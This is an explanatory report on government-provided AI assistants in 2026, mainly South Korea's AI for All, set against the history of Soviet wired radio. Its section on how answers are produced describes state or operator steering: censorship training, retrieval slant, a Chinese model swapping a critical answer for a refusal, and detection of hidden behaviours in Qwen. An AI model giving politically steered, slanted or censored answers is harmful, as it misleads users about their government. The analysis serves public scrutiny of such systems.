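# State-mandated household communication technology and default government AI assistants

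## What a default government assistant is and why household media are a useful comparison

A default government assistant is an AI assistant that a state provides, funds or requires and that people get unless they choose another. An AI assistant is software, such as ChatGPT, that answers questions and carries out tasks in response to requests in ordinary language. Governments began offering such assistants to the general public only recently, but for about a century they have supplied or controlled household communication technology, the devices and services that people use at home to receive or exchange information. Examples include the Soviet Union's wired loudspeakers, which could not tune to another station, and Minitel, the French state's home terminal. These cases offer some evidence of what happens when a government chooses how households learn about the world.

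A government assistant can be a guidance assistant, which only explains or delivers official services, or a general-purpose assistant, which answers questions on any subject, including politics and news. America.gov, which the US government launched in September 2026, is a guidance assistant. It draws on more than 29,000 official sources and answers questions about benefits and eligibility, but cannot yet file an application, according to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026). *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) notes that tax, health information and visas are other typical subjects for government chatbots. A guidance assistant that misstates a rule can cause someone to lose a benefit. A general-purpose assistant can also bias what people hear about the government that supplies it. The boundary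 between the two is not firm, since someone who asks why a benefit has shrunk is asking about both a service and politics.

States have respectable reasons to enter this field. In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* (2024), Bruce Schneier argued that publicly funded models could guarantee universal access and set a standard of price, quality and ethics for private companies to match. He wanted these models to compete with corporate AI, not replace it. People are also turning to AI for official information, whether or not their government provides an assistant. *RADAR* (2026) cites a survey in which 21% of Australians said they used generative AI to find out about government services.

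### Four degrees of state involvement

How much a default matters depends largely on how difficult, expensive or legally risky it is to use another source. Switching becomes harder as the state becomes more involved.

The state can offer an assistant for free and let people ignore it. South Korea's programme is an example; *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year* describes it as free for the public. Even then, people have some incentive to use the state's assistant if private alternatives charge.

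A *preinstalled* assistant is already on the phone or computer when the buyer first turns it on. Using another is still legal and may cost nothing, but the user has to find it, install it and remember to open it.

An assistant is *needed for public services* when people must go through it to do things like claim a pension or book a hospital appointment, even if they can use something else for news and conversation. *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the US administration wants America.gov to be the main portal for federal services. A main portal is still optional as long as the older websites, telephone lines and offices stay open.

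An assistant is *compulsory* when the law obliges people to have or use it, or forbids the alternatives. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, point out that governments can reach this result without building anything, by allowing only approved models or banning the rest. A ban on rivals makes a nominally voluntary assistant compulsory for anyone who wants an assistant at all.

A programme can move from one degree of compulsion to another while its software stays the same. If a ministry closes its telephone line, people who could ignore the assistant before must now use it to get a pension.

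### How an assistant produces an answer

An assistant is a product built around a language model, the trained component that produces its text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates the distinction with GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. When someone types a question, the software typically sends the model the operator's standing instructions, any documents it has looked up and the question itself. The model then generates a reply piece by piece, and a filter may check the reply before the user sees it. A provider can shape the answer at each of these steps, and at two earlier points during the model's training.

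Developers begin training a model by collecting, cleaning and filtering an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. The model practises predicting the next fragment of text, which adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. A provider can influence the result by leaving material out or adding more of it. Ball and Hackemann rate this as the most expensive point of control, because it requires training a model from scratch, and also the deepest, because a model cannot describe an event missing from its data unless later training or a supplied document fills the gap. The political positions in a model's training data and in its answers tend to match. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared the positions of training documents on eight policy issues with those of three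 families of models and found an average correlation of 0.88. They stress that this does not prove cause. An experiment in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* comes closer. Waight, Yang and colleagues gave an open model extra training on as few as 6,400 Chinese state media documents, and its answers became more pro-government.

After this stage, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well produce another question, about the capital of Germany. Developers therefore train it further on pairs of questions and good answers. They then have people rank several answers to the same question, and adjust the model to produce answers like those ranked highly. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, explains that this work has political content because somebody has to write rules for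 the people doing the ranking. Those rules determine which questions have a right answer, which are matters of opinion and when the assistant should decline to reply. A state can also write such rules. Ball and Hackemann cite reporting that China's internet regulator requires providers to prepare between 5,000 and 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

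*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that later training is not a removable layer over a neutral core, because it changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and the original data already had its own omissions and slant. Outsiders can sometimes work out roughly at what stage a slant entered a model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on Qwen, a Chinese model, that adjusted the early version until its internal activity matched the finished version's on harmless text. The match carried over to other subjects but broke down on topics sensitive in China, while the American model Llama 2 showed no such gap. This result is consistent with a change during later training, but it does not show whether anyone intended the change.

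Operator instructions, usually called the system prompt, are far easier to change. They are written in plain language, and the company or agency running the assistant places them before every conversation. Neumann, Pi and Singh explain in *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) that these instructions take precedence over the user's requests and that most providers keep them secret. Operators can also change them quickly. On 9 July 2025, xAI deleted a line encouraging its assistant Grok to make politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Three days later it added a similar line back, and on 15 July it told the model not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of the company or its owner, Elon Musk.

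System prompts, however, give only loose control over an assistant. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) reviewed 287 papers and found contradictory claims about what system prompts can achieve, even as American and European policymakers had begun to treat them as something to inspect and regulate. If a government published its assistant's instructions, citizens would usefully learn what it intended, but they would still have to test what the assistant does. Filters are blunter. Ball and Hackemann report that journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

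Many assistants also look things up before answering, a step called retrieval, so whoever picks the sources influences the answer. Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, asked models 1,907 questions after giving them articles on the same event from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning American outlets. The answers repeated the articles' slanted selections of facts, more so for some political leanings than others. An answer could be lopsided even if every fact in it was accurate. Judging slant is partly subjective, and the human annotators agreed only moderately, so the exact proportions should be treated with some caution. A government assistant that retrieves only official pages will likewise tend to give the official selection of facts, even if nobody has told it to favour the government.

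This kind of steering can affect what people believe. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) turned one commercial model into a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checker without retraining it, by restricting the news sites it could search and rewriting its instructions. Across two experiments with 705 participants, people's trust in news headlines changed after they consulted the chatbot, even when it was wrong and even though coloured labels showed the leaning of each source it cited. Because the researchers changed the sources and instructions together, they could not determine which mattered more.

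A government that trains its own model can use every control point. One that rents a company's model can normally write instructions, choose documents and add filters, but it inherits the company's training and any rules the company does not let customers override. Google is the technology partner for America.gov, for example, so users cannot tell from the government's name on an assistant who shaped a given answer.

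### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to a loudspeaker, a terminal and an assistant. The answers are simplest for an ordinary radio set bought in a shop in a country with several stations.

| Question | An ordinary radio set |
|---|---|
| Who pays for and installs the device? | The household buys it and plugs it in. |
| Who decides what it carries? | Broadcasters choose the programmes. The state licenses them and in some countries owns them. |
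| What does it cost to use something else? | A turn of the dial, provided another station is in range and the law permits listening. |
| What flows back to the provider? | Nothing through the set itself. Broadcasters rely on letters and audience surveys. |
| What else do people need the device for? | Very little. A household that switches it off loses the programmes and no more. |

The answers have to be read together. State payment alone is weak evidence of control, because a government can subsidise a receiver that picks up its opponents. Control over programmes matters less when listeners can tune to other stations, which they cannot do on a wired loudspeaker with no dial. The last question matters because people can stop using a propaganda channel fairly easily, but not one that also handles their pension.

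The biggest difference between an assistant and a radio is the return channel, which is whatever carries information from the user to the provider, such as letters or chat logs. An assistant cannot work without one because it has to receive a question before it can answer. Providers often keep and study this material, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the analysis of user feedback among the normal stages of development after launch. Law and engineering therefore determine whether a government can read individual conversations, whereas the way an ordinary radio set was built made anything comparable impossible.

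### What the comparison can support

Policy researchers commonly compare cases, usually with a warning about the comparison's limits. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) drew lessons on transparency from the oil and tobacco industries but said that AI need not follow the same course. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work comparing AI with nuclear technology, found that such comparisons can help show what to avoid, even where they provide no template to copy.

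Only a handful of state schemes to put communication technology in homes are well documented, partly because those schemes were dramatic. Historians have written less about ministries that distributed receivers to little effect. The sample therefore probably overstates how often such schemes change a society, and it cannot provide a reliable failure rate.

The device, the regime and the period also vary together. A dictatorship that puts loudspeakers in homes usually also censors newspapers and imprisons critics, so public silence is weak evidence of the loudspeaker's effect. The most informative comparisons are ones where one thing changed and much else stayed the same, such as one broadcasting system before and after a change of government.

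The technology also differs. A loudspeaker gives everyone in range the same words, so neighbours can argue about them and a critic can write them down, whereas an assistant composes a private answer for each person. In 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, Timoneda varied only the political identity that the user revealed in passing. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT took a position and mirrored every kind of user, Google's Gemma refused them all, and Grok accommodated only conservatives. Grok's behaviour also changed between two releases. Unlike a recording of a broadcast, a single recording of an assistant therefore cannot represent what the public heard.

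Some assistants can also act for the user. Developers connect models to browsers, memory and other software so that they can complete tasks with little supervision, and a government assistant of this kind could file a claim or fail to file it. Loudspeakers offer no precedent for this, and Minitel offers only a partial one. But users can at least ask an assistant for the opposing view, which listeners could not do with a loudspeaker.

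Historical evidence of this sort can show that something is possible and how it happens. It can also refute sweeping claims. For example, one state-funded service that kept its independence for decades disproves the idea that public money always brings political control. If governments with little else in common had the same trouble with the same feature, such as a receiver that allowed no other station, it is reasonable to suspect that a similar feature could cause trouble in an assistant. We cannot estimate from history how likely a particular programme is to go wrong or how much it would affect opinion. Those estimates require tests on assistants themselves, like the ones Timoneda and He and colleagues ran.

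## Government AI assistants in 2026

South Korea's government has gone further than most towards offering its whole population a general-purpose assistant. Its programme, AI for All, is meant to provide a chatbot and, later, AI agents that carry out tasks such as bookings and payments. The state supports three competing consortia rather than building the assistant itself. The telephone operators SK Telecom and KT lead one each, and Kakao, the company behind the messaging app KakaoTalk, leads the third.

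The Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communications technology) opened bidding on 13 July 2026 and chose the consortia on 28 August. Closed testing began in October. 김 (2026) reports in *SKT는 전화, 카카오는 카톡, KT는 TV…'모두의 AI' 15일 출시* that all three services will open on 15 December. As of 5 December, what is known about the services comes from plans, announcements and tests.

The government gives two main reasons for the programme. *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year* mentions the digital divide and the country's reliance on foreign services, whose owners can raise prices or withdraw a product at will. Han (2026), in *Can AI be a public utility?*, reports that officials compare the ability to use AI to arithmetic and Hangeul, the Korean alphabet. Han also quotes a policy expert, Pranab Baruah, who calls the programme "essentially an industrial policy".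 Both descriptions fit, but the programme can widen access just by giving AI to people who had none, while to succeed as industrial policy it must also get people to choose Korean assistants over ChatGPT. This gives the government an interest in steering them.

### Telephone, television and KakaoTalk

SK Telecom's service, A-dot All, will let people call or text a designated number and get a reply from the AI without installing an app. It is intended for older people and others who struggle with apps and websites. KT's service, Ieum Cube, will be available through an app, the web, the Daum portal and KT's internet television service. Kakao's Toktok Baksa will appear inside KakaoTalk as a character users can chat with. 최 and 윤 (2026), in *전화·포털·카톡 ‘AI비서’ 3사 승부… 개인정보·안전성 관건*, also report that Kakao is working with two LG companies to extend its assistant to phone calls and household appliances.

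Of these channels, KakaoTalk comes closest to making an assistant the default. The app has 49 million users (박, 2026, *SKT '수요'·KT '이음'·카카오 '편리'…모두의 AI 개발 시동*) in a country of about 52 million people. Nearly everyone with a phone will therefore be able to use Kakao's assistant without installing anything, much like a preinstalled assistant. AI for All is still optional. People will probably have to sign up for each of the three services separately, and they remain free to use a foreign one.

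The companies are relying on this kind of convenience. 안 (2026), *'모두의 AI' 하나로 묶일까…정부 "공동 브랜드·접점 검토" [일문일답]* reports that at a ministry briefing on 4 September, a Kakao vice-president conceded that Korean services might not be able to beat American tools on performance alone for now. KT's representative said that the company had brought in Daum because general search and conversation would not attract enough users by themselves.

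The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, has since been more confident. He told the cabinet on 1 December that the services had reached more than 90% of the performance of paid foreign ones, according to 김 (2026), in *李대통령 "모두의 AI 무료 제공 반대"…데이터 배당 제안*. The article describes no test behind that figure. If the Korean services win many users while remaining weaker than ChatGPT, their place in KakaoTalk and on the television will probably be a large part of the reason.

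### Money and computing power

The state's largest contribution is computing power. Language models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), specialised chips that are expensive to buy or rent. Han reports that the government is providing up to 512 Nvidia B200 GPUs in 2026.

*'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions* (Nam, 2026) estimates how many people 256 B200 chips could serve. One B200 running a medium-sized model can produce about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per second, so 256 can produce about 2.56 million. If each user asks four questions a day and each answer takes 500 tokens, each user needs 2,000 tokens a day. The service also needs spare capacity for busy periods, when Nam assumes that demand reaches six times the daily average. On these assumptions, the chips could serve about 18.4 million people a day, fewer than the 23 million South Koreans who already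 use generative AI.

That estimate is optimistic for the service the government wants. Nam's calculation uses a model with 70 billion weights, but SK Telecom has developed one with 500 billion. Each chip can serve fewer people at once with a larger model. Long conversations also use more tokens, as will agents that work through a task in several steps.

The ministry's budget for 2027 is 250 billion won. Kim Kyung-man, who heads its AI policy office, explained the parts at the September briefing:

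| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Renting about 2,000 B200 GPUs | about 170 billion won |
| Direct support for running the services, at 10 billion won per consortium | 30 billion won |
| Expanding the range of AI agents | 50 billion won |

The ministry does not plan to divide the GPU money equally. Kim expects the ministry to know by about March 2027 how many people use each service and how active they are, and said busier services could receive more. Such a rule would reward companies for making something people want, but also for prolonging conversations, since a long, pointless conversation counts as more activity than a short, correct answer about a pension. The ministry could reduce this problem by including accuracy or completed tasks in the formula.

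The user targets add to the pressure because a launch on 15 December leaves about two weeks to meet those for 2026. SK Telecom and Kakao each want 5 million monthly users by the end of 2026 and 10 million in 2027. KT is also aiming for about 5 million in 2026 and is preparing its system to handle 20 million, although its representative said it would not recruit users too aggressively.

The price was unsettled at the start of December. The ministry had promised a free service without usage limits, but President Lee Jae Myung told the cabinet that making it free was not desirable. According to 최 (2026), in *李 “무료 반대”…15일 첫선 '모두의 AI' 구독료, 지역화폐로 환급될까*, Lee argued that people place little value on free things and that companies with guaranteed support have little reason to work hard. He suggested that users might pay and get the money back, perhaps in local currency, a voucher for spending in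 a particular area. Another suggestion was to give people AI coupons and let the companies compete for them.

If the refund or coupon applied only to AI for All, a person who preferred ChatGPT would give up a public benefit as well as paying for any subscription. The foreign service would remain legal and its price might not change, but the price gap between it and AI for All would widen.

The government does not intend to fund the services indefinitely. In July the president's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, said that the state would bear the early risk and withdraw once the market could sustain itself, according to 최 (2026), in *靑 김용범 “모두의 AI로 인공지능 주권 확보…시장 돌면 정부는 퇴장”*. In late November 최 and 윤 still listed finding a business model that could keep the services free after that point as one of the unsolved problems. Advertising and commission on purchases are possible sources of income, but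 both would give a company a financial interest in what its assistant recommends, so ending state funding would not by itself make the answers impartial.

### Who shapes the answers

The government's clearest rule about content concerns the origin of the models. According to Nam, the bidding terms require at least 50% of the models in a service to be Korean foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many uses), independently trained by their makers. At least 30% of usage must also go to Korean models from other companies. Han describes both figures as shares of usage and the second as a further 30%. That reading would leave up to a fifth of usage for other models, possibly including foreign ones.

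This requirement spreads influence among several developers. *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts* (Nam, 2026) reports, for example, that Kakao's consortium will use both its own Kanana models and LG's EXAONE. One company's training decisions therefore cannot determine every answer, and a suspicious user can put the same question to all three services. But the same ministry funds all three, and a company that depends on it for computing power has a reason to avoid embarrassing it, even if no official ever asks for a change.

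KT also plans to combine its assistant with Daum's search engine to provide current information about Korea, which gives Daum some influence over the answers. *KT컨소시엄 17개사 한자리에⋯'모두의 AI' 12월 출시 준비 속도* (안, 2026) describes a first version that answers questions on topics including weather, shares, entertainment and people, and questions about people can easily be about politicians.

Demand for answers of this general kind appears high. *전국민 무료 ‘모두의 AI’ 내달 출시… 공공데이터 접근 권한 등 기준 정비해야* (이, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 people aged 20 to 59, in which 68.5% wanted to use AI for All to search for information and get answers, but only 38.6% wanted help with government support and public services. The survey left out people aged 60 and over, for whom SK Telecom's telephone service might be most useful.

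No known rule governs how the services must handle political questions, but politicians are already arguing about what the rule should be. On 1 December, Lee Jun-seok, a lawmaker from the opposition Reform Party, called for minimal guardrails on questions about politics and society, according to 송 (2026), in *이준석 "모두의 AI, 정치·사회 질문에 '가드레일' 안돼...답변 제한 최소화해야"*. Guardrails are restrictions that make an assistant refuse a request or limit its reply.

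People may blame the government for a false or partisan answer from a company's model, because every screen will carry the AI for All brand beside the company's service name. Refusing all political questions would be simple to apply and would spare the ministry some accusations of bias, but it would also stop people asking about the record of the government that pays for the service. A rule that permits political answers needs a way to test whether they treat parties alike, and the ministry has not announced one.

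### Conversations, official records and mistakes

South Korea's leaders openly want the data that the return channel will bring. At the same cabinet meeting, President Lee argued that heavier use would supply more data and improve Korean models, and he proposed a "data dividend" for the people who contribute. Bae suggested that users who share data from their activity could receive reward points. Rewarding people for their data would acknowledge its value, but it would give those short of money the strongest reason to give up their privacy. As reported, neither proposal specifies who would hold the data or for how long.

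No specific rule has come to light on whether officials may read conversations. Without one, access would presumably depend on the country's general law on privacy and criminal investigation. The National IT Industry Promotion Agency is discussing privacy and safety measures with the consortia. The agency's job is to promote the industry, so it differs from the independent public AI bodies that some researchers have proposed.

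The companies will also need data from the state. SK Telecom intends to connect its assistant to Government24, the state's online service portal, and to an identity-checking service so that people can obtain 83 kinds of certificate. Twenty-seven government agencies plan to introduce 46 public AI services, 31 in 2026 and 15 in 2027. These include tax advice, personalised health management and the detection of children and teenagers in crisis. People will be able to reach the services through apps and messaging services they already use.

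In mid-November, the government still had no common standard for how much administrative data privately developed assistants could access. 이 reports that public agencies are unwilling to open all their records to companies, and that existing laws set conditions according to the type of data and its purpose. The head of the privacy commission, Song Kyung-hee, had argued in September that a user's one-time consent was not enough for AI agents, and that organisations should keep checking that an agent uses its powers properly and be able to prove it. The ministry planned to use the results of the closed tests to set access rules before launch, but in late November it was still pursuing talks with other departments.

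Liability was just as unclear. An assistant might give a user the wrong deadline or file an application the user never wanted. Experts said the government needed to establish whether the company or the public agency would be responsible, and where users could complain and seek redress. South Korea's AI Basic Act already requires providers to disclose that a service uses AI and to label its output. It also requires explanations and human supervision for high-impact systems. These requirements may help someone discover a mistake, but a person who has lost a benefit also needs to know who will restore it.

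The staged launch limits the immediate risk because the 2026 versions are mainly chatbots, and most specialised agents will follow in 2027. This gives the ministry some time to settle who is responsible for the assistants' actions before they start to act for large numbers of people. The ministry also has a red team, which deliberately looks for weaknesses, and is assembling another team to handle public comments.

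### Malta's ChatGPT subscriptions

Malta chose to offer its citizens an existing foreign product. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement with the government to give them a free year of ChatGPT Plus, a paid version of its assistant. To qualify, people must complete a University of Malta course on what AI can and cannot do and how to use it responsibly. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority, a state body, manages distribution, and the scheme is also meant to reach citizens abroad.

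Malta offers people a general-purpose assistant, ChatGPT, but the state's involvement is slight. People can ignore the offer and must make some effort to accept it. The announcement does not describe any Maltese control over the model, its instructions or its sources. A minister who disliked an answer about the government would therefore have to persuade OpenAI to change it. South Korea's ministry, by contrast, funds the companies that run its assistants and helps decide how much computing power they get.

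The arrangement leaves Malta dependent on a foreign supplier, which South Korea is trying to avoid. As with any use of ChatGPT, subscribers' questions go to OpenAI. The announcement sets out no special privacy terms and does not address whether Maltese authorities could obtain conversations. Unless the government renews the offer, users will have to pay or return to a free service after a year. By then, many may have habits and saved work that make leaving inconvenient. The course could offset some of this influence if it teaches people to check answers and compare assistants, but the announcement includes no evaluation of the course's effects.

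### Guidance assistants in Britain, Ukraine and Poland

Other European governments have limited their assistants to official business. Britain's GOV.UK Chat answers from the government's published guidance, and people have to opt in to use it. Its narrow range of sources makes it a poor tool for influencing views on the news, but it may still misinterpret them.

The British government claims 90% accuracy for GOV.UK Chat, while critics have found mistakes in its answers about tax. Even if the claim is right, a person with a complicated problem may need several answers, and at least one may be wrong. If each had an independent 90% chance of being correct, the chance that five were all correct would be about 59%. Errors are probably not independent, though, and cluster around difficult cases, so the average may understate accuracy for someone asking about a bank holiday and overstate it for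 someone with two jobs and a tax debt. Accuracy figures for each subject would be more useful to both than a single average.

Ukraine's Diia.AI is part of Diia, the state's digital service platform. It explains public services and can also deliver some of them. People can check an explanation before acting on it, but a mistaken application may already be with an official by the time they notice the error. Diia.AI is currently an additional way to reach the state, but because it can complete transactions, it would be easier to turn into one that people need for public services.

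Poland has placed its guidance assistant inside mObywatel, the state's app for digital identity documents and public services. People who already have the app get the assistant automatically, but they can ignore it and still use their documents. This is a weaker form of state involvement than the phone apps that some governments have tried to require.

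## Soviet wired radio

People can use a different assistant from the government ones described above, but a Soviet household whose only radio was a wired speaker had no such choice. Wired speakers were a normal way to listen to radio in the Soviet Union for decades. By the early 1930s, 80% of listeners got their radio through wired points at home or at work, according to "Russia in the Microphone Age" (2015), a short essay by the historian Stephen Lovell about his book on Soviet radio.

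Wired radio began to reach large numbers of people only at the end of the 1920s. In *How Russia Learned to Listen* (2011), Lovell traces its spread around Nizhnii Novgorod. In October 1928 the city and its workers' settlements had 343 wired listening points and 4,667 privately owned receivers. The wider region had just over 4,500 points a year later and nearly 44,000 by October 1931. That was still only one for every 35 families, so people mostly listened together, in village reading rooms, workers' clubs, barracks and town squares. After the Second World War the Communist Party made the spread of radio part of reconstruction, and home speakers became much more common.

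### From Moscow to the home

*Radio and Television in the Soviet Union* (Durham, 1965) describes the mature network. Durham, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had spent six months of 1964 in the country, and the US Defense Department paid for the work.

A programme usually started at Central Broadcasting in Moscow, which supplied the core of the schedule for the whole country. It travelled by long or medium wave to nearby networks, by short wave to remote ones, and by cable within Moscow and its suburbs. Republics and regions relayed it and added their own programmes. The last stage was the local exchange, a small relay station that might serve a town, a factory or a farm. It picked up the broadcast, usually with an aerial, and sent it along wires to speakers in homes. The same wires could feed loudspeakers in squares and workshops.

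An exchange with a microphone or a record player could also transmit its own programs. These never went on the air, so only people on that exchange's wires could hear them.

The home speaker consisted mainly of a transformer, a loudspeaker, a volume control and a switch. The listener could turn it down or off, but everything else depended on the exchange, which until the 1960s could carry only one programme at a time.

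The state supervised even the smallest of these broadcasts. Two or three people on a farm or in a factory typically produced about half an hour of material roughly three times a week. Inspectors from the broadcasting administration checked it and, in the official phrase, helped "eliminate errors". Editors at higher levels planned their themes a month ahead to fit current policy.

Durham described a collective farm near Dnepropetrovsk, in Ukraine, where the chairman often used the wired radio exchange to address the members. The farm had 1,100 people in 600 households, spread over about 3,000 hectares, and almost every home had a speaker. Durham thought that state mergers had made farms so large that most families needed a wired link for the daily running of the farm. Anyone who switched off the speaker to avoid propaganda would therefore also miss notices about work.

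The appendix to Durham's report gives one wired speaker for every 6.7 people in 1961, or about 32 million speakers in a population of 215 million. Just over half of them, 16.7 million, were in the countryside. Moscow had the largest local network, with more than 1.5 million speakers.

Durham writes that there were half as many tunable radios as wired speakers in 1953 and about the same number by 1963. Her appendix implies only about 23 million tunable sets in 1962, which suggests that there were still slightly fewer of them than wired speakers. Official Soviet totals did not always agree, so it is more certain that tunable radios were catching up than when the two became equal in number.

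### Why the state chose wire

Soviet leaders said they preferred wired radio because it was cheaper, sounded better, let farms and factories make their own announcements, and gave the state almost complete control over propaganda.

Durham doubted that wired radio was cheaper or sounded better than wireless. Wire was cheap at first because engineers could use existing telephone lines, but a larger network needed more complicated connections and constant maintenance. The sound was better only through first-class speakers. In its hurry to connect the country, the state seems to have installed many third-class ones, which Durham compared to a crude public address system.

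She accepted that wire provided a local channel and control over content, but she saw a danger in both. An enemy who seized the network during a war could broadcast to listeners who had no other station. The risk also exists in peacetime, because whoever runs the network next gains the same power over its listeners, whatever its builders intended.

Control may not have been the main motive in the early years. A review of Lovell's *Russia in the Microphone Age* describes control as an incidental benefit of a system that suited a country where many people could not afford a radio. Poverty explains the lack of a tuner about as well as censorship does, since a government can end up with listeners who cannot change the station simply by buying the cheapest equipment.

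State factories then made listeners less captive by producing radios that could tune, 1.3 million in 1952 and 4.25 million in 1962. A good one was still expensive. In the mid-1960s a wired speaker cost between 4 and 8 rubles in city shops, while the Spidola, a popular portable with five short-wave bands, cost about 75 and was rarely in stock. For a family that had only a speaker, price and scarcity were much of what made switching difficult.

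The state also limited what the new radios could receive. From 1958, factories left wavelengths shorter than 25 metres off sets for the home market, presumably to exclude foreign stations that used them. The state could not easily abandon short wave altogether, because many Soviet stations in Siberia and other thinly populated regions broadcast on it. The export model of the Spidola received wavelengths down to 13 metres, and some Soviet citizens managed to get one.

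People with wired speakers could not choose between programmes until 1962, when a selector that attached to the speaker came into use. It was first used on a large scale in Moscow. All the programmes it offered were Soviet. Buyers had to pay for the selector up front, but they could buy a tunable radio on credit.

### Cautious broadcasters

The state controlled what people could hear, but this did not make them listen closely. Lovell writes that from the late 1920s censors examined radio scripts before broadcast, and that the authorities were especially anxious about mistakes in live speech. Supervisors looked for everything from mispronounced words to unorthodox opinions. A review of *Russia in the Microphone Age* quotes Lovell as saying that "the penalties for even minor errors were severe".

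Broadcasters had little reason to attempt anything lively when dull programmes were safe and a bold one could ruin their careers or, under Stalin, endanger their lives. Around 1933 the authorities also declared radio subordinate to print and the stage. Producers who had been trying new forms went back to reverent versions of the classics, and radio's low status discouraged original people from working in it.

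Tape recording, which came into use in the 1940s, strengthened the censors. According to the same review, broadcasters in other countries adopted tape because it was convenient, but Soviet broadcasters valued it for removing unrehearsed remarks. Durham cites an estimate that 70% of programmes broadcast in 1960 were taped. Yet Lovell points out that recording also reassured people who worked on less political subjects, since they no longer had to fear every slip. By the late 1940s they were making accomplished drama and children's programmes.

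Much of the other output remained dull. In February 1960 the newspaper *Izvestia* printed a listener's complaint about local radio in Kursk province. One evening it had broadcast a long talk on preparing millet seed for sowing, which listeners had already heard many times, followed by a stiffly written article on farming and an item about how a collective farm grew sugar beet. *Izvestia* was a government newspaper, so its decision to print the letter suggests that officials knew the programmes were dull.

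The reviewer infers from Lovell's history that heavy prescription kept radio from having the social and political effect the state wanted. The war years were an exception, when broadcasts caught the public mood and raised morale. But Lovell also found that people who grew up with postwar radio often remember programmes such as *The Club of the Famous Captains* fondly, and do not think of the radio of that time as mind-numbing. In one episode, characters left their books in a school library at night to talk, sing and tell stories.

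A state monopoly could evidently make programmes that people loved, at least where politics was not the main purpose. It is harder to say what they believed about the news. Mikkonen, reviewing Lovell's *Russia in the Microphone Age*, explains that historians depend heavily on interviews because Soviet officials distrusted opinion polls and the KGB archives are inaccessible. Lovell's evidence also comes mainly from Moscow, Leningrad and Gorky (now Nizhnii Novgorod), and listeners in Siberia or the non-Russian republics may have felt differently.

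### Letters from listeners

Listeners responded mainly by post, as they did with ordinary radio. National radio received 246,210 letters in 1949, fewer than 195,000 in 1951 and 403,000 in 1958. The number fell in the last years of Stalin's rule, and most of the rise came after his death in 1953. The audience was also growing and stations were asking for letters, so the totals do not show whether people felt freer to write.

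Durham found that most of the letters that stations requested from listeners were about personal problems or poor local services, not programmes. Officials sometimes acted on them. When a listener reported that a village in the Tomsk region had neither electricity nor radios, the broadcasters passed the letter to the district Party secretary, who later replied that the village now had radios and that work on a power plant had begun. The story appears in a book edited by the head of Soviet broadcasting, who had an incentive to choose a success.

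Residents of the town of Tarusa had less success when they complained about a loudspeaker at the communications office, which ran almost around the clock and could be heard five kilometres away. They asked for quiet, pointing out that the surrounding buildings already had radios or wired speakers. Officials filed the complaints and, according to *Izvestia* in 1959, answered that the loudspeaker was "operating according to instructions".

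Stations also read letters on the air, and on one day in March 1959 Ukrainian radio built its entire schedule around them. Durham warns that editors selected letters to suit the current campaign and sometimes had them written to order, which made them a poor guide to public opinion. People also wrote only what they were willing to tell the authorities, so the letters were probably much more useful for detecting a broken service than for detecting distrust of the state.

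That distrust appears to have been considerable. Soviet researchers began to study public attitudes seriously around 1965, partly because of foreign radio, and published fragments of their findings. The American researcher Maury Lisann estimated from those fragments that 20% to 30% of the population, and perhaps more, doubted the credibility of all Soviet sources of information (quoted in Parta, 2007, *Some Observations on the Impact of Western Broadcasting to the USSR*).

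### The audience for foreign radio

Soviet radio gave a large public radios that could tune to different stations, and some of those people became devoted listeners to Western ones. In *Russia in the Microphone Age* (2015), Lovell calls this the "supreme irony" of Soviet radio, because its greatest triumph made possible its greatest failure. The most popular Western stations were Voice of America, the BBC, West Germany's Deutsche Welle and Radio Liberty, an American-funded station that concentrated on Soviet affairs.

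R. Eugene Parta, who directed audience research at Radio Liberty, produced the most extensive estimates of the Soviet audience for Western radio. Parta (2007) drew on more than 50,000 interviews with Soviet citizens travelling abroad between 1972 and 1990. Few people could travel abroad, and those who did were not typical, so his team used a computer simulation from MIT to project their answers onto all Soviet adults. They estimated that about a quarter of adults listened each week between 1978 and 1990, which was more than 50 million people in 1989. Communist Party members listened at about the same rate as everyone else.

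Parta's department had an interest in finding a large audience because, as he recalls in *Under the Radar* (2022), its figures helped Radio Liberty survive attacks from American officials and members of Congress. Soviet researchers had no such interest but found something similar. Parta's *Comparison of SAAOR Findings with Data from the Archives of the Institute* (2007) reports that the Soviet Academy of Sciences surveyed 6,365 people in six cities in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Of these, 27% listened to Western radio weekly and another 35% less often. The survey left out the countryside, where listening was probably rarer, so it supports the scale of Parta's estimates more than the exact figure.

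In the Soviet survey, about 69% gave music and entertainment as a reason for listening to Western stations, and 33% wanted information that differed from the official view; respondents could choose more than one reason. When asked about trust, 37% said they trusted the broadcasts at least partly, 32% said they did not, and 31% gave no opinion. Some people may have been reluctant to tell a Soviet interviewer that they trusted an enemy station, so the true level of trust could have been higher.

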